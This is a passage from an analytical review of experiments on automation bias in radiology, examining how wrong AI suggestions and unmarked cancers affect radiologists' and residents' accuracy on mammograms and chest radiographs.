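On these assumptions, incorrect suggestions lower accuracy by about 30 points in every group. Very experienced readers adopt fewer suggestions, but they have more correct answers to lose. The gap between their accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions is much smaller because they gain less from correct ones. With 70% of suggestions correct, as in the set of 40, the inexperienced group would gain about 12 points overall and the very experienced group's accuracy would stay roughly the same.

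These losses are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. If readers could partly tell right suggestions from wrong ones, or if the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder, the implied unaided accuracy on those mammograms would be lower, and so would the loss. The 49% for inexperienced readers is at least plausible, since Cîrlig and colleagues found that residents with three to 12 months of breast imaging experience matched the experts in 46.6% of unaided readings. That study used different mammograms and a different reference standard, so the similar figures could be a coincidence.

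The loss in accuracy also depends on which wrong categories the AI suggests. The AI was simulated, so the researchers designed its mistakes, and there is no reason to expect a real algorithm to make the same ones. A real algorithm may err mostly on ambiguous images, where a reader has little basis for objecting, or it may occasionally suggest a category so far off that nobody would accept it. The distance between the suggested and true categories should therefore matter a good deal. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a related experiment on priming by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, measured how far each radiologist's grade was from the true category and from the suggested one, which helps distinguish following the AI from ordinary misgrading.

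The AI's first ten suggestions were all correct. No group began with a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those early correct suggestions from the readers' ordinary willingness to accept advice. Inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own grading skill a two, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The AI was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, or 76%.

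It is unclear whether this makes the estimate too high or too low for clinical practice. A radiologist who sees a new tool make an obvious mistake on its first day may trust it less than these readers did. But radiologists could trust a tool more after it performs well on thousands of mammograms than after ten correct suggestions. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

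Both inexperienced and experienced readers also got faster as the experiment went on, according to a figure caption in RSNA's release. They may have been getting used to the task or examining the images less carefully. The researchers could not tell which from grades and reading times, which is one reason they planned to use eye tracking. Others have since applied that method to cancers the AI leaves unmarked.

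### Correct grades with wrong decisions

Dratsch and colleagues scored only the category, but patients are affected by the management decision that follows it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) scored both in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They had ChatGPT-4 Turbo write 15 fictional breast imaging reports (five benign, five intermediate and five malignant). Two radiologists edited the reports and agreed on the correct category and management for each.

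Twenty radiology residents read the written reports without images. Each report included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage and a statement interpreting it. Every case had one version with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of the two. The residents assigned a BI-RADS category and then chose annual screening, short-term follow-up, additional imaging or biopsy.

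Residents chose the correct management in 84.0% of cases with a suitable estimate and 67.3% of those with a wrong one. They chose the correct BI-RADS category in 72.7% and 62.0% of cases, respectively, but this difference was not statistically significant. The same 15 cases appeared with both kinds of estimate, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the 17-point gap in management. But the study had no unaided group, so not all of the gap can be attributed to harm from wrong estimates.

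The effect of wrong estimates also differed sharply by training. Among residents in their first three years, management accuracy was 77.3% with suitable estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. Among those in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, it was 90.7% and 89.3%. The gap in grading accuracy may also have been smaller because the scoring was more lenient than in the mammogram experiment. A grade counted as correct if it fell in the right group (1–2, 3 or 4–5), so confusing a 4 with a 5 was not an error.

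When residents assigned the correct category despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the management indicated by the estimate in 18 of 93 cases (19.4%). A resident could give a suspicious lesion a suspicious category and still not choose the management that category called for. All 18 cases would count as successes in an experiment that scored only the category.

Each resident saw each case once, with the AI's estimate already in the report, so there was no earlier decision to change. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues nevertheless describe these residents as having altered their management to follow the AI. Some of the 18 might have chosen the wrong management without it.

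They also draw a broader conclusion that their data do not support. They report that the opposite combination, a wrong category with correct management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, and infer that trainees often choose the category independently but defer to the AI on management. In the 150 evaluations with wrong estimates, however, residents chose the correct category 93 times and the correct management 101 times. Evaluations with a wrong category but correct management must therefore outnumber those with a correct category but wrong management by eight. If there were 18 of the latter, there were at least 26 of the former, or 17% of the 150.

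The results for malignant cases are better evidence that the estimates influenced management separately from the category. With suitable estimates, the early-stage residents chose the correct management in 23 of 25 evaluations but the correct category in only 11. In at least 12 evaluations, they chose the right management despite choosing the wrong category, perhaps because the risk estimate was high. With wrong estimates, correct management dropped to 12 of 25 and correct categories to four. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that the low number of correct categories partly reflects a skill gap unrelated to AI. That gap would also explain why these residents relied on the estimate when choosing management.

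Because the reports already described the findings, the experiment tests how residents weigh a written description against a number. It can't show whether a wrong estimate changes where a radiologist looks or what they notice. The residents also answered anonymously online without supervision, so they could have consulted someone else.

### Why residents changed their grades

Both experiments used planted errors and recorded only the final answer. Cîrlig and colleagues instead used a real product, BreastView, and asked residents why they had changed their minds. Ten residents each graded all 223 breasts without AI, giving 2,230 readings. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with the software's output and their original grades, and kept or changed each grade. BreastView marks suspicious regions and reports a level of suspicion, but the residents had to translate that into a BI-RADS category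 themselves.

They changed the category in 216 readings (9.7%), mostly in the direction the output suggested.

| Software output | Readings | Category raised | Category lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1,460 | 12 | 67 |
| Low suspicion | 70 | 1 | 5 |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 49 | 16 |
| High suspicion | 330 | 63 | 3 |

The 9.7% is a share of all readings, including the many in which the software gave the resident no reason to reconsider, so it cannot be compared with the rates at which readers follow wrong advice. The residents probably also changed fewer answers because they could see their first ones, as in the laryngeal study.

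Whenever they changed a category, the residents had to choose one of three reasons. In 79 of the 216 cases (36.6%), they said the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked. In 70 (32.4%), they said they trusted the AI over their initial judgment, and in the other 67 (31.0%), the reason was something else or unclear. The true share of changes made in deference to the AI could be higher or lower than 32.4%, since people do not always know why they changed their minds and some of those 67 changes may also have been deference.

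Residents also lowered the category 67 times after the software reported no findings, which gave them no region to check. They may have rightly corrected an overcautious first assessment or abandoned a correct suspicion because of the software's result.

Of the 216 changes, 131 moved closer to the experts' category, 80 moved further from it and five stayed equally far from it. The 80 are not all harmful switches, because a resident whose first grade was already wrong could move further from the experts. The software also may not have caused them, since no group reread the images without AI. The reference standard was the experts' opinion, without pathology, so it is unknown how many of these changes would have affected a patient with cancer.

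Residents moved 63 readings from below category 4, the threshold for biopsy, to category 4 or 5, and moved 33 in the opposite direction. Of the 300 readings of breasts that the experts placed in category 4 or 5, the number that residents also placed there rose from 216 (72.0%) to 247 (82.3%), with almost no change in false alarms. This overall improvement doesn't show how many of the 33 downward moves were wrong, because the totals are consistent with any number from 0 to 32.

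In another 325 readings, residents kept the category and changed only their confidence in it. They attributed 271 of these changes (83.4%) to trust in the AI and only 18 to an overlooked finding. Across the study, confidence rose far more often than it fell, although more than half of the original categories differed from the experts'. A resident who becomes surer of a wrong category may be less likely to question it or ask a colleague, even though they have not made a harmful switch.

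## Lesions the AI leaves unmarked

In experiments, radiologists find fewer of the cancers that the software fails to mark than they do when working without it, even though they have the same images in both cases.

Software that misses a cancer can leave the whole mammogram unmarked, which may reassure the reader. It can also mark a harmless area instead, which may draw the reader's attention away from the cancer.

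### From a missing mark to a missed cancer

Radiologists see fine detail only near where their eyes rest, so they examine a mammogram by moving their gaze from place to place, and each pause is called a fixation. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast screening radiologists and counted any part of the breast within 2.5 degrees of a fixation as covered. Without AI, fixations covered an average of 11.1% of the breast area. The radiologists saw the rest only in peripheral vision, which detects obvious masses much better than faint ones.

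AI marks change where radiologists look. With AI support, the same radiologists looked at the region containing the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their fixations covered only 9.5% of the breast. This helps if the mark is on the cancer, but it makes the reader less likely to find a cancer elsewhere in the breast.

Radiologists also have to decide when to stop searching an image. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, explain that people don't clearly remember where they have already looked and can rarely check a complex scene exhaustively. In an experiment described in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, people who had just examined a scene for three seconds were poor at marking where they had looked. A radiologist may therefore skip a region without noticing. After checking every mark the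 AI made, or seeing that it made none, the radiologist may feel the search is complete and stop sooner than they would have without the software.

A missing mark can also affect how a radiologist judges a cancer they have already looked at. Some cancers resemble harmless tissue, and a radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow may take the missing mark as evidence that it is benign.

Researchers who study eye movements sort missed lesions by how long the reader looked at them. In a search error, the reader never looks at the lesion. In a recognition error, the reader looks too briefly to register it as suspicious. In a decision error, the reader looks for longer and then dismisses it. Recall records don't show which error occurred, because the reader doesn't recall the woman in any of these cases.

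### Cancers that older CAD missed

In a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, an older CAD system, 50 readers each read 180 cases with and without the software. Their average sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The software missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers respond to its failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), including 30 cancers, of which the software had missed 20. It had put no marks on nine of those 20 mammograms and had marked only other areas on the remaining 11.

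Twenty readers from the trial read the new cases with CAD and recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. To check whether the cases were unusually hard, Alberdi and colleagues gave them to 19 different readers without CAD, who recalled 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
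| 11 cancers, marks only elsewhere | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| 12 healthy women, marked | 92% | 87% | +5 points |
| 18 healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% | +6 points |

Six experienced readers looked at the cancers again after learning where each one was, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on the mammogram. With those six cancers excluded, readers recalled 33% of the women with cancer whose mammograms CAD had left unmarked when they had CAD, and 54% when they did not.

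CAD may not account for all of that 21-point gap. The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with CAD also did nine points worse on cancers that it had marked correctly. This difference was not statistically significant, and since a correct mark should not hide a cancer, it may reflect chance or a group less inclined to recall women in general. Subtracting nine points from each gap leaves a loss of about 12 points on the blank mammograms and three on those with misplaced marks. This suggests that blank mammograms misled readers more than misplaced marks did, but only five blank mammograms with detectable cancers were left.

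The readers had some reason to trust a mammogram that CAD left unmarked. In each of the trial's three sets of 60 cases, CAD left one or two cancers and six to 11 healthy cases unmarked. An unmarked mammogram therefore had between a one-in-12 and a one-in-four chance of containing cancer, compared with one in three among all the women. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked mammograms contained cancer, or one in three, so the readers' habit of trusting them became much riskier.

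Alberdi and colleagues did not tell the readers that the software would miss more cancers. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before. Five thought its prompts were more useful than in the trial, because fewer were distracting. Telling people that CAD can be wrong does not necessarily prevent over-reliance, which *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found even after a strong warning.

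Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched less thoroughly and others saw an abnormality but reinterpreted it when CAD did not mark it. The original trial provides some evidence of reinterpretation. When readers working without CAD were unsure whether to recall a healthy woman, their decision with CAD tended to move closer to "no recall". Readers with doubts had presumably already seen something, so reassurance is a more likely explanation than a shorter search. The evidence is indirect, though, and readers are not very consistent anyway. The same reader made different recall decisions with and without CAD in about 28% of cases.

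The loss may also be smaller than 21 points. Patient Care's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reports another study of CAD. Among visible masses diagnosed as cancer within a year, radiologists identified 37.4% of the unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it, so the loss associated with the missing marks was about seven points. For marked cancers, the figures were 82.7% and 83.1%. Radiologists found a much smaller share of the unmarked cancers even without CAD, so most of the difference between the two groups arose because the unmarked cancers were harder to detect.

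### Whether CAD hindered the best readers

The British trial's average of no effect could have hidden gains for some readers and losses for others. To find out, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, measured the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's skill without CAD as

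$$\text{discriminating ability}=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1$$

A reader who recalls every woman with cancer and no healthy woman scores 1, and one who recalls women at random scores 0. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two statistical models, one for reading with CAD and one for reading without it. Each model estimated the probability that a reader would recall a woman with cancer, given the reader's ability and how difficult the cancer was to detect. They calculated the effect of CAD by subtracting the second estimate from the first.

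For the 44 readers who scored below 0.65, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. For the six who scored higher, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 percentage points on the 15 harder ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). Without CAD, these six had recalled about 40% of the women with harder cancers, so with it they lost more than a third of those correct decisions. The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the harder ones.

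Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect when they separated the cancers by whether CAD had marked them correctly, so their study does not show that the best readers found difficult cancers by themselves and then dismissed them because CAD had not marked them. The finding that these readers did worse with CAD also depends on about 90 decisions, roughly 13 of which account for the whole loss, and the researchers chose the dividing line of 0.65 after seeing where the effect appeared.

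Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. The six readers were ranked best based on their readings without CAD, and some of them were probably lucky in that session. Their results would have tended to drop in another session whether or not they used CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues think this is unlikely because ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity, but the p value was 0.08, so a correlation remains quite possible. The analysis is better evidence that averages can hide opposite effects than that experts are especially vulnerable.

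### Fourteen cancers missed by a current AI system

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme while they used a current AI product from Lunit. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read the same cases with it six weeks later. The AI marked regions that it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. The reference standard was pathology or three years of follow-up.

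The researchers enriched the test set with the AI errors shown in the table. In the other cases, the AI correctly marked 26 cancers and left six healthy cases unmarked.

| Cases with wrong AI output | Measure | Median without AI | Median with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy cases the AI marked | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

The median reader identified ten of the 14 cancers the AI missed when reading without AI, and between five and six when reading with it. All ten readers probably found fewer of these cancers with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p value of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity. If Taib and colleagues ran an exact version of their statistical test on one score per reader, a value that low is possible only if all ten readers' scores changed in the same direction.

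On the healthy cases, wrong output was associated with better decisions. The median reader correctly cleared three of the 14 women without AI and between five and six with it. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. Only two did after the AI displayed three false marks, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers, since a low score suggests that the marked area is probably harmless and may make a false mark less alarming than one without a score.

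Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Other experiments show the same combination. Alberdi and colleagues' readers with CAD had lower sensitivity and slightly higher specificity than those without it, though the difference in specificity was not significant. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that, in a test set with a high proportion of cancers, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%, while mean reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

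AI could cause such a general shift by reassuring readers. But all ten of Taib and colleagues' readers read the cases without AI first, and no group read them twice without AI, so repetition could also have contributed. Taib and colleagues' abstract does not report accuracy on the 26 correctly marked cancers, which would help to separate these explanations, since a general reluctance to recall should have lowered it too. Still, 32 points is a large drop to attribute to repetition alone, particularly for experienced readers.

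The experiment does not show how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening, because the researchers deliberately included a high proportion of cancers that the AI missed (14 of 40). They also tested only one company's product, and Hall notes that the readers had little previous experience with AI. Taib and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for marks so that the AI misses fewer cancers. The threshold in this experiment was already low, and the AI left an area unmarked only if it scored the area below 10.

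### Small changes in gaze and a large loss of sensitivity

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it (p = 0.03). The average fixation also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts of the study disagree about which cases this happened in. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, and AuntMinnieEurope's commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* also claims that readers spent less time looking at those cases.

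The researchers' abstract reports the shorter fixations for healthy cases with false marks. In the discussion in their *Radiology* paper, which Hall quotes, they interpret the finding as "a quicker, more superficial review of FP [false-positive] prompts". The only evidence that readers searched less on the missed cancers is therefore that they made fewer fixations per second.

That difference is small. AuntMinnie reports that readers with AI took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks. In that time, the two rates give about 12 fixations without AI and 11 with it.

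A rough calculation shows how little one lost fixation should matter if all fixations are equally useful. Suppose that each has the same independent chance of revealing the cancer. Without AI, the median reader missed 29% of the 14 cancers. With about 6% fewer fixations, the expected share of missed cancers would be

$$0.29^{0.44/0.47}\approx 0.31$$

Readers would miss 31% of the cancers, but the median reader with AI missed 61%. Under the same assumption, the number of fixations would have to fall by about 60% to produce that loss.

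A small drop in the average fixation rate could hide a serious failure to search if the lost fixation was the one that would have landed on the cancer. Readers may also have spent less time on each mammogram, which would reduce the total number of fixations by more than the rate suggests. A rate for the whole mammogram does not show whether the reader looked at the cancer. Determining that would require measuring how long each reader looked at the cancer itself, with and without AI.

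The measure also seems to leave out many of the readers' fixations. Recorded fixations averaged 0.47 per second and lasted about half a second each, so they would fill only about a quarter of the reading time. People normally make several fixations per second when looking at a picture, so the researchers probably counted only longer pauses or those in particular areas.

Some of the differences in gaze could also be due to chance. If Taib and colleagues tested both eye measures on all four kinds of case, they made eight comparisons. Even if AI had no effect on gaze, eight independent tests would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one p value below 0.05. Chance is a less likely explanation for the shorter fixations, which had a p value of 0.001, but the effect was only 0.02 seconds. Familiarity could have contributed to it, because a case may seem easier on a second reading.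 In *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026) found that 20 readers made the shortest fixations on cases that were easy for both radiologists and AI, and the longest on cases that were difficult for both.

Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort that left cancers undetected. Their data are compatible with this, but readers probably looked at and dismissed a good share of the cancers they missed. Most of these cancers were visible, since readers had found them without AI, and gaze changed far less than decisions did. The higher specificity on healthy cases also suggests that readers were dropping suspicions they would otherwise have acted on. None of this directly shows that a particular reader looked at a cancer and dismissed it.

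### Better average accuracy with a narrower search

Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with AI even though they looked at less of the breast. In their study, 12 radiologists read 150 mammography examinations with and without Transpara, an AI system that scores regions from 1 to 100. Half of the examinations were from women with cancer.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p value |
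|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | 0.33 |
| Breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion region | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 0.006 |
| Time until first fixation on the lesion region | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 0.13 |

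The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy woman. It rose clearly, but the gains in sensitivity and specificity could have been due to chance. Gommers and colleagues conclude that AI made the search more efficient.

The results of Gommers and colleagues and those of Taib and colleagues can both be true because AI errors had different weight in the two experiments. Gommers and colleagues averaged over all examinations, whereas Taib and colleagues deliberately included many AI errors and reported the effect on those cases separately. Suppose the AI in the Gommers study had missed a tenth of the cancers, and readers lost 32 points of sensitivity on those. This would have lowered overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. A gain of just under 10 points on the other nine-tenths would then have produced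 the observed overall rise of 5.5 points.

The narrower search could contribute to both results. Radiologists who spend an extra second on a marked cancer have more time to recognise it. If they take that second from the rest of the breast, they lose little when the cancer is under the mark but have less time to find it when it is elsewhere. This would also explain why Taib and colleagues saw no change in fixations when the AI was right, since radiologists can shift their gaze between regions without changing the number of fixations per second or their length.

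Reassurance can also help or harm, depending on whether the AI is right. In the RSNA release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers explains that a low AI score probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. A woman whose cancer receives a low score would get the same faster reading. Gommers acknowledges that relying on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers, but considers the risk relatively low because AI can perform as well as radiologists. That performance is a reason to expect fewer wrong suggestions, but it doesn't make a radiologist more likely to find a cancer that the AI has scored low.

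Gommers and colleagues also classified the missed cancers as search, recognition or decision errors. According to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a summary of the study on HealthManagement.org, the rates of these errors did not change with AI. This doesn't support the idea that AI makes radiologists miss lesions mainly because they never look at them. But the comparison covers all the missed cancers, including those the AI had marked, so it can't show what happens when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked.

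The way the software displayed its output may also have limited the harm. A figure in RSNA's release compares how much of the breast radiologists covered before and after they switched on the AI's markers, which means they could first look at an image without them. This may be why AI did not lead them to look at the lesion any sooner. It also gave them a chance to find a cancer the AI had not marked before the markers could draw their attention elsewhere.

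Marks do not always narrow the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest radiographs, found that readers located lesions sooner and looked at them for longer when boxes were visible from the start. But they also spent longer on the whole image, and they did not cover less of the lungs, unlike readers in the Gommers study, who covered less of the breast.

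## Wrong findings on chest radiographs

A chest radiograph can show dozens of conditions, including pneumonia, heart failure, a collapsed lung, a broken rib and a tumour, sometimes several in one patient, whereas radiologists read a screening mammogram for one disease. It also flattens the chest into a single picture, so the ribs, heart and diaphragm cover parts of the lungs. The 6.8-cm tumour that a radiologist in Seoul missed until the AI pointed it out was in an area overlapping the diaphragm. *Beyond the First Read* (2025), a paper on software that checks radiologists' finished readings, describes overlooked but visible abnormalities on chest radiographs as common.

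Because chest radiographs can show so many different findings, software can detect a real abnormality but mislabel it. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray* shows the radiograph of a 71-year-old man with fibrosis (scarring) in both lungs. Four AI tools all labelled the scarring as airspace disease, in which fluid or pus fills the air sacs, as in pneumonia. The hospital's own report correctly identified the fibrosis. A doctor who followed the tools might have treated the man for an infection.

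Accuracy also varies widely between products. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that seven AI devices for detecting lung cancer on chest radiographs had sensitivities from 20.8% to 77.8% and specificities from 58.9% to 98.4%.

Chest radiographs also have a more mixed group of readers than breast screening images do. Emergency and ward physicians, who have much less imaging training than radiologists, often look at chest radiographs themselves and may have to act before a radiologist has reported the image.

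### Wrong advice for radiologists and other physicians

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. All reviewed the same eight cases online, each with a chest radiograph, a short patient history and advice with findings and a diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Each participant received accurate advice in six cases and wrong advice in two, chosen at random. The wrong diagnoses came with plausible findings that supported them.

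Radiologists were 40.1 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 37.5 points more accurate. Gaube and colleagues also report the shares of participants who accepted both wrong diagnoses and who rejected both. Because every participant received exactly two wrong diagnoses, readers can calculate the average accuracy from these shares.

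| Physicians | Correct with accurate advice | Correct with wrong advice | Accepted both wrong diagnoses | Rejected both wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | about 90% | about 50% | 27.5% | 28.3% |
| Internal and emergency medicine | about 75% | about 38% | 41.7% | 17.3% |

The two gaps are nearly the same size, but the radiologists were much better than the other physicians at telling accurate advice from wrong advice. Participants scored a point for accepting accurate advice or rejecting wrong advice, so the table also shows how often they rejected each kind. Radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and 10% of the accurate ones, while the other physicians rejected 38% of the wrong ones and 25% of the accurate ones.

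The scoring probably inflated participants' accuracy when the advice was wrong, because anyone who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as correct, even if they proposed another wrong one.

Nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so the gaps don't show how much harm the wrong advice did. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation. Two cases with especially large gaps had disease behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where readers often miss it. A physician who doesn't know to check those areas is unlikely to notice that the advice is wrong.

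Gaube and colleagues call the participants who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and conclude that some physicians are consistently so, but two cases per person are too few to show this. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both by chance. The actual shares were 27.5% and 28.3%. If every other physician had a 62% chance, 39% would accept both and 14% would reject both, compared with 41.7% and 17.3% in the experiment. Physicians may well differ in how easily advice misleads them, but the results would have been similar if they did not.

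### What physicians said about the advice and what they did

Participants also rated the advice on a seven-point scale for agreement, usefulness, trust and willingness to consult the source again. Radiologists rated it about half a point lower when they thought it came from AI rather than a colleague, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought. Either way, a survey in which radiologists say they distrust AI is poor evidence that they would catch its mistakes.

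Radiologists partly recognised the wrong advice, rating it a point lower than accurate advice. The other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Both groups were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones, so some who followed wrong advice seem to have had doubts.

Since the label made no difference, physicians' over-reliance here was not specific to AI, and a wrong opinion from a colleague would mislead them too. But Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can show its diagnosis first and lead them to look for confirmation.

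*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, which tested whether marking the relevant area on the image helps. This time all the advice was correct, and the main analysis covered 222 physicians and six cases. Annotations raised the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 points (p = 0.042), which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not statistically significant.

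Less specialised physicians rated advice more highly when it came with correct annotations, and the annotations helped them accept advice they would otherwise have rejected. An annotation on the wrong area might also persuade them to accept a mistake, but the experiment included no wrong advice, so it could not test this.

### The same 90 radiographs read four times

The experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, cited earlier for its unaided baseline, includes wrong output with and without a box on the image. Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions, usually several months apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the others, a simulated AI labelled each image "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter also read the result aloud.

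The AI labels were identical in every session, with 78 right and 12 wrong, but the radiologists believed they were testing a different real product each time, with an area under the curve above 0.85. In one session, the researchers said they would save the AI results, and in another they said they would delete them. In the last, they saved the results and drew a box around the suspicious region whenever the label was "Abnormal".

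| Session | Missed cancers among the 4 labelled "Normal" | CT scans requested for the 8 healthy patients labelled "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result saved, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result saved, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong output increased errors in all three AI sessions, although the rise in unnecessary CT requests in the session with a box was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). The radiologists were more accurate with AI than without it when the output was right.

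Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the disagreement will be on record. A radiologist who overrules a saved "Abnormal" and is wrong could have a hard time defending the decision in court. The results are consistent with this for the healthy patients (p = 0.03), but the difference for missed cancers could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

The box seems to have reduced missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04). This is surprising, because the missed cancers were labelled "Normal" and so had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other radiographs saved effort, which left the radiologists more energy to search the images without one. But the session with boxes always came last, on the radiologists' fourth reading of the same images, so practice could also explain the improvement. The two sessions without boxes were in random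 order, which makes the comparison between saved and deleted results fairer.

Both effects also depend on very few decisions. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who partly saw through the cover story, and the other five made only 20 decisions per session on the four mislabelled cancers. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, but a fall of 12 points corresponds to two or three of those 20 decisions, and the difference between saved and deleted results for healthy patients to about two out of 40. The increase in errors from wrong output is much larger than either effect and better supported. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues have since tested boxes of varying precision, according to RSNA.

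Bernstein and colleagues think the harm would be greater in practice, because they deliberately mislabelled images that radiologists were likely to read correctly on their own. This is a reasonable argument for the four cancers, which the radiologists almost never missed without AI. It doesn't fit the eight healthy patients, for whom the radiologists requested a CT scan about half the time without any AI output.

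### A better AI and a worse one

The simulated AI was equally accurate in every session, but the Seoul study *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared two real models that differed in accuracy. First, 20 thoracic radiologists and 10 residents read 120 chest radiographs without AI. The researchers then divided them into two groups of equal ability. Both groups read the images again, one with the high-accuracy model and the other with the low-accuracy model. None of the readers knew that there were two models.

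Readers' area under the curve rose from 0.77 to 0.82 with the high-accuracy model and stayed at 0.75 with the low-accuracy one. Lee and colleagues also found that readers changed their first reading to follow the AI in 224 of 334 cases (67%) with the high-accuracy model and in 229 of 386 (59%) with the low-accuracy one. Each group made 1,800 readings in the second session, so the 334 and 386 are probably the cases in which the AI disagreed with the reader's first answer.

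These changes include both corrections and new errors, so neither percentage is a rate of harmful switches, but the gains in accuracy allow a rough estimate of how many switches were harmful. RSNA reports that the better model raised sensitivity from 0.53 to 0.63 and specificity from 0.88 to 0.94. Across 15 readers, 63 cancers and 60 healthy patients, this is a net gain of about 150 correct readings. If the whole gain came from the 224 changes, at most about 37 of them went from right to wrong, since 187 corrections minus 37 new errors is 150.

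The low-accuracy model brought no improvement, so readers must have made about as many new errors as corrections. Up to half of the 229 changes, or about 115, could have been harmful. This is an upper limit, because some changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another. The estimate also doesn't account for changes that readers made for reasons unrelated to the AI.

Readers followed the worse model's advice only eight percentage points less often than the better model's, even though the worse model did not help them overall. They could partly tell the models apart, but not nearly well enough to protect themselves from the worse model's errors.

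Chang Min Park, who led the study, suggests that the rate was higher with the better model because readers came to trust it after reading a fairly large number of cases, according to RSNA. This is plausible, since readers who repeatedly see a tool find real tumours have reason to believe it the next time.

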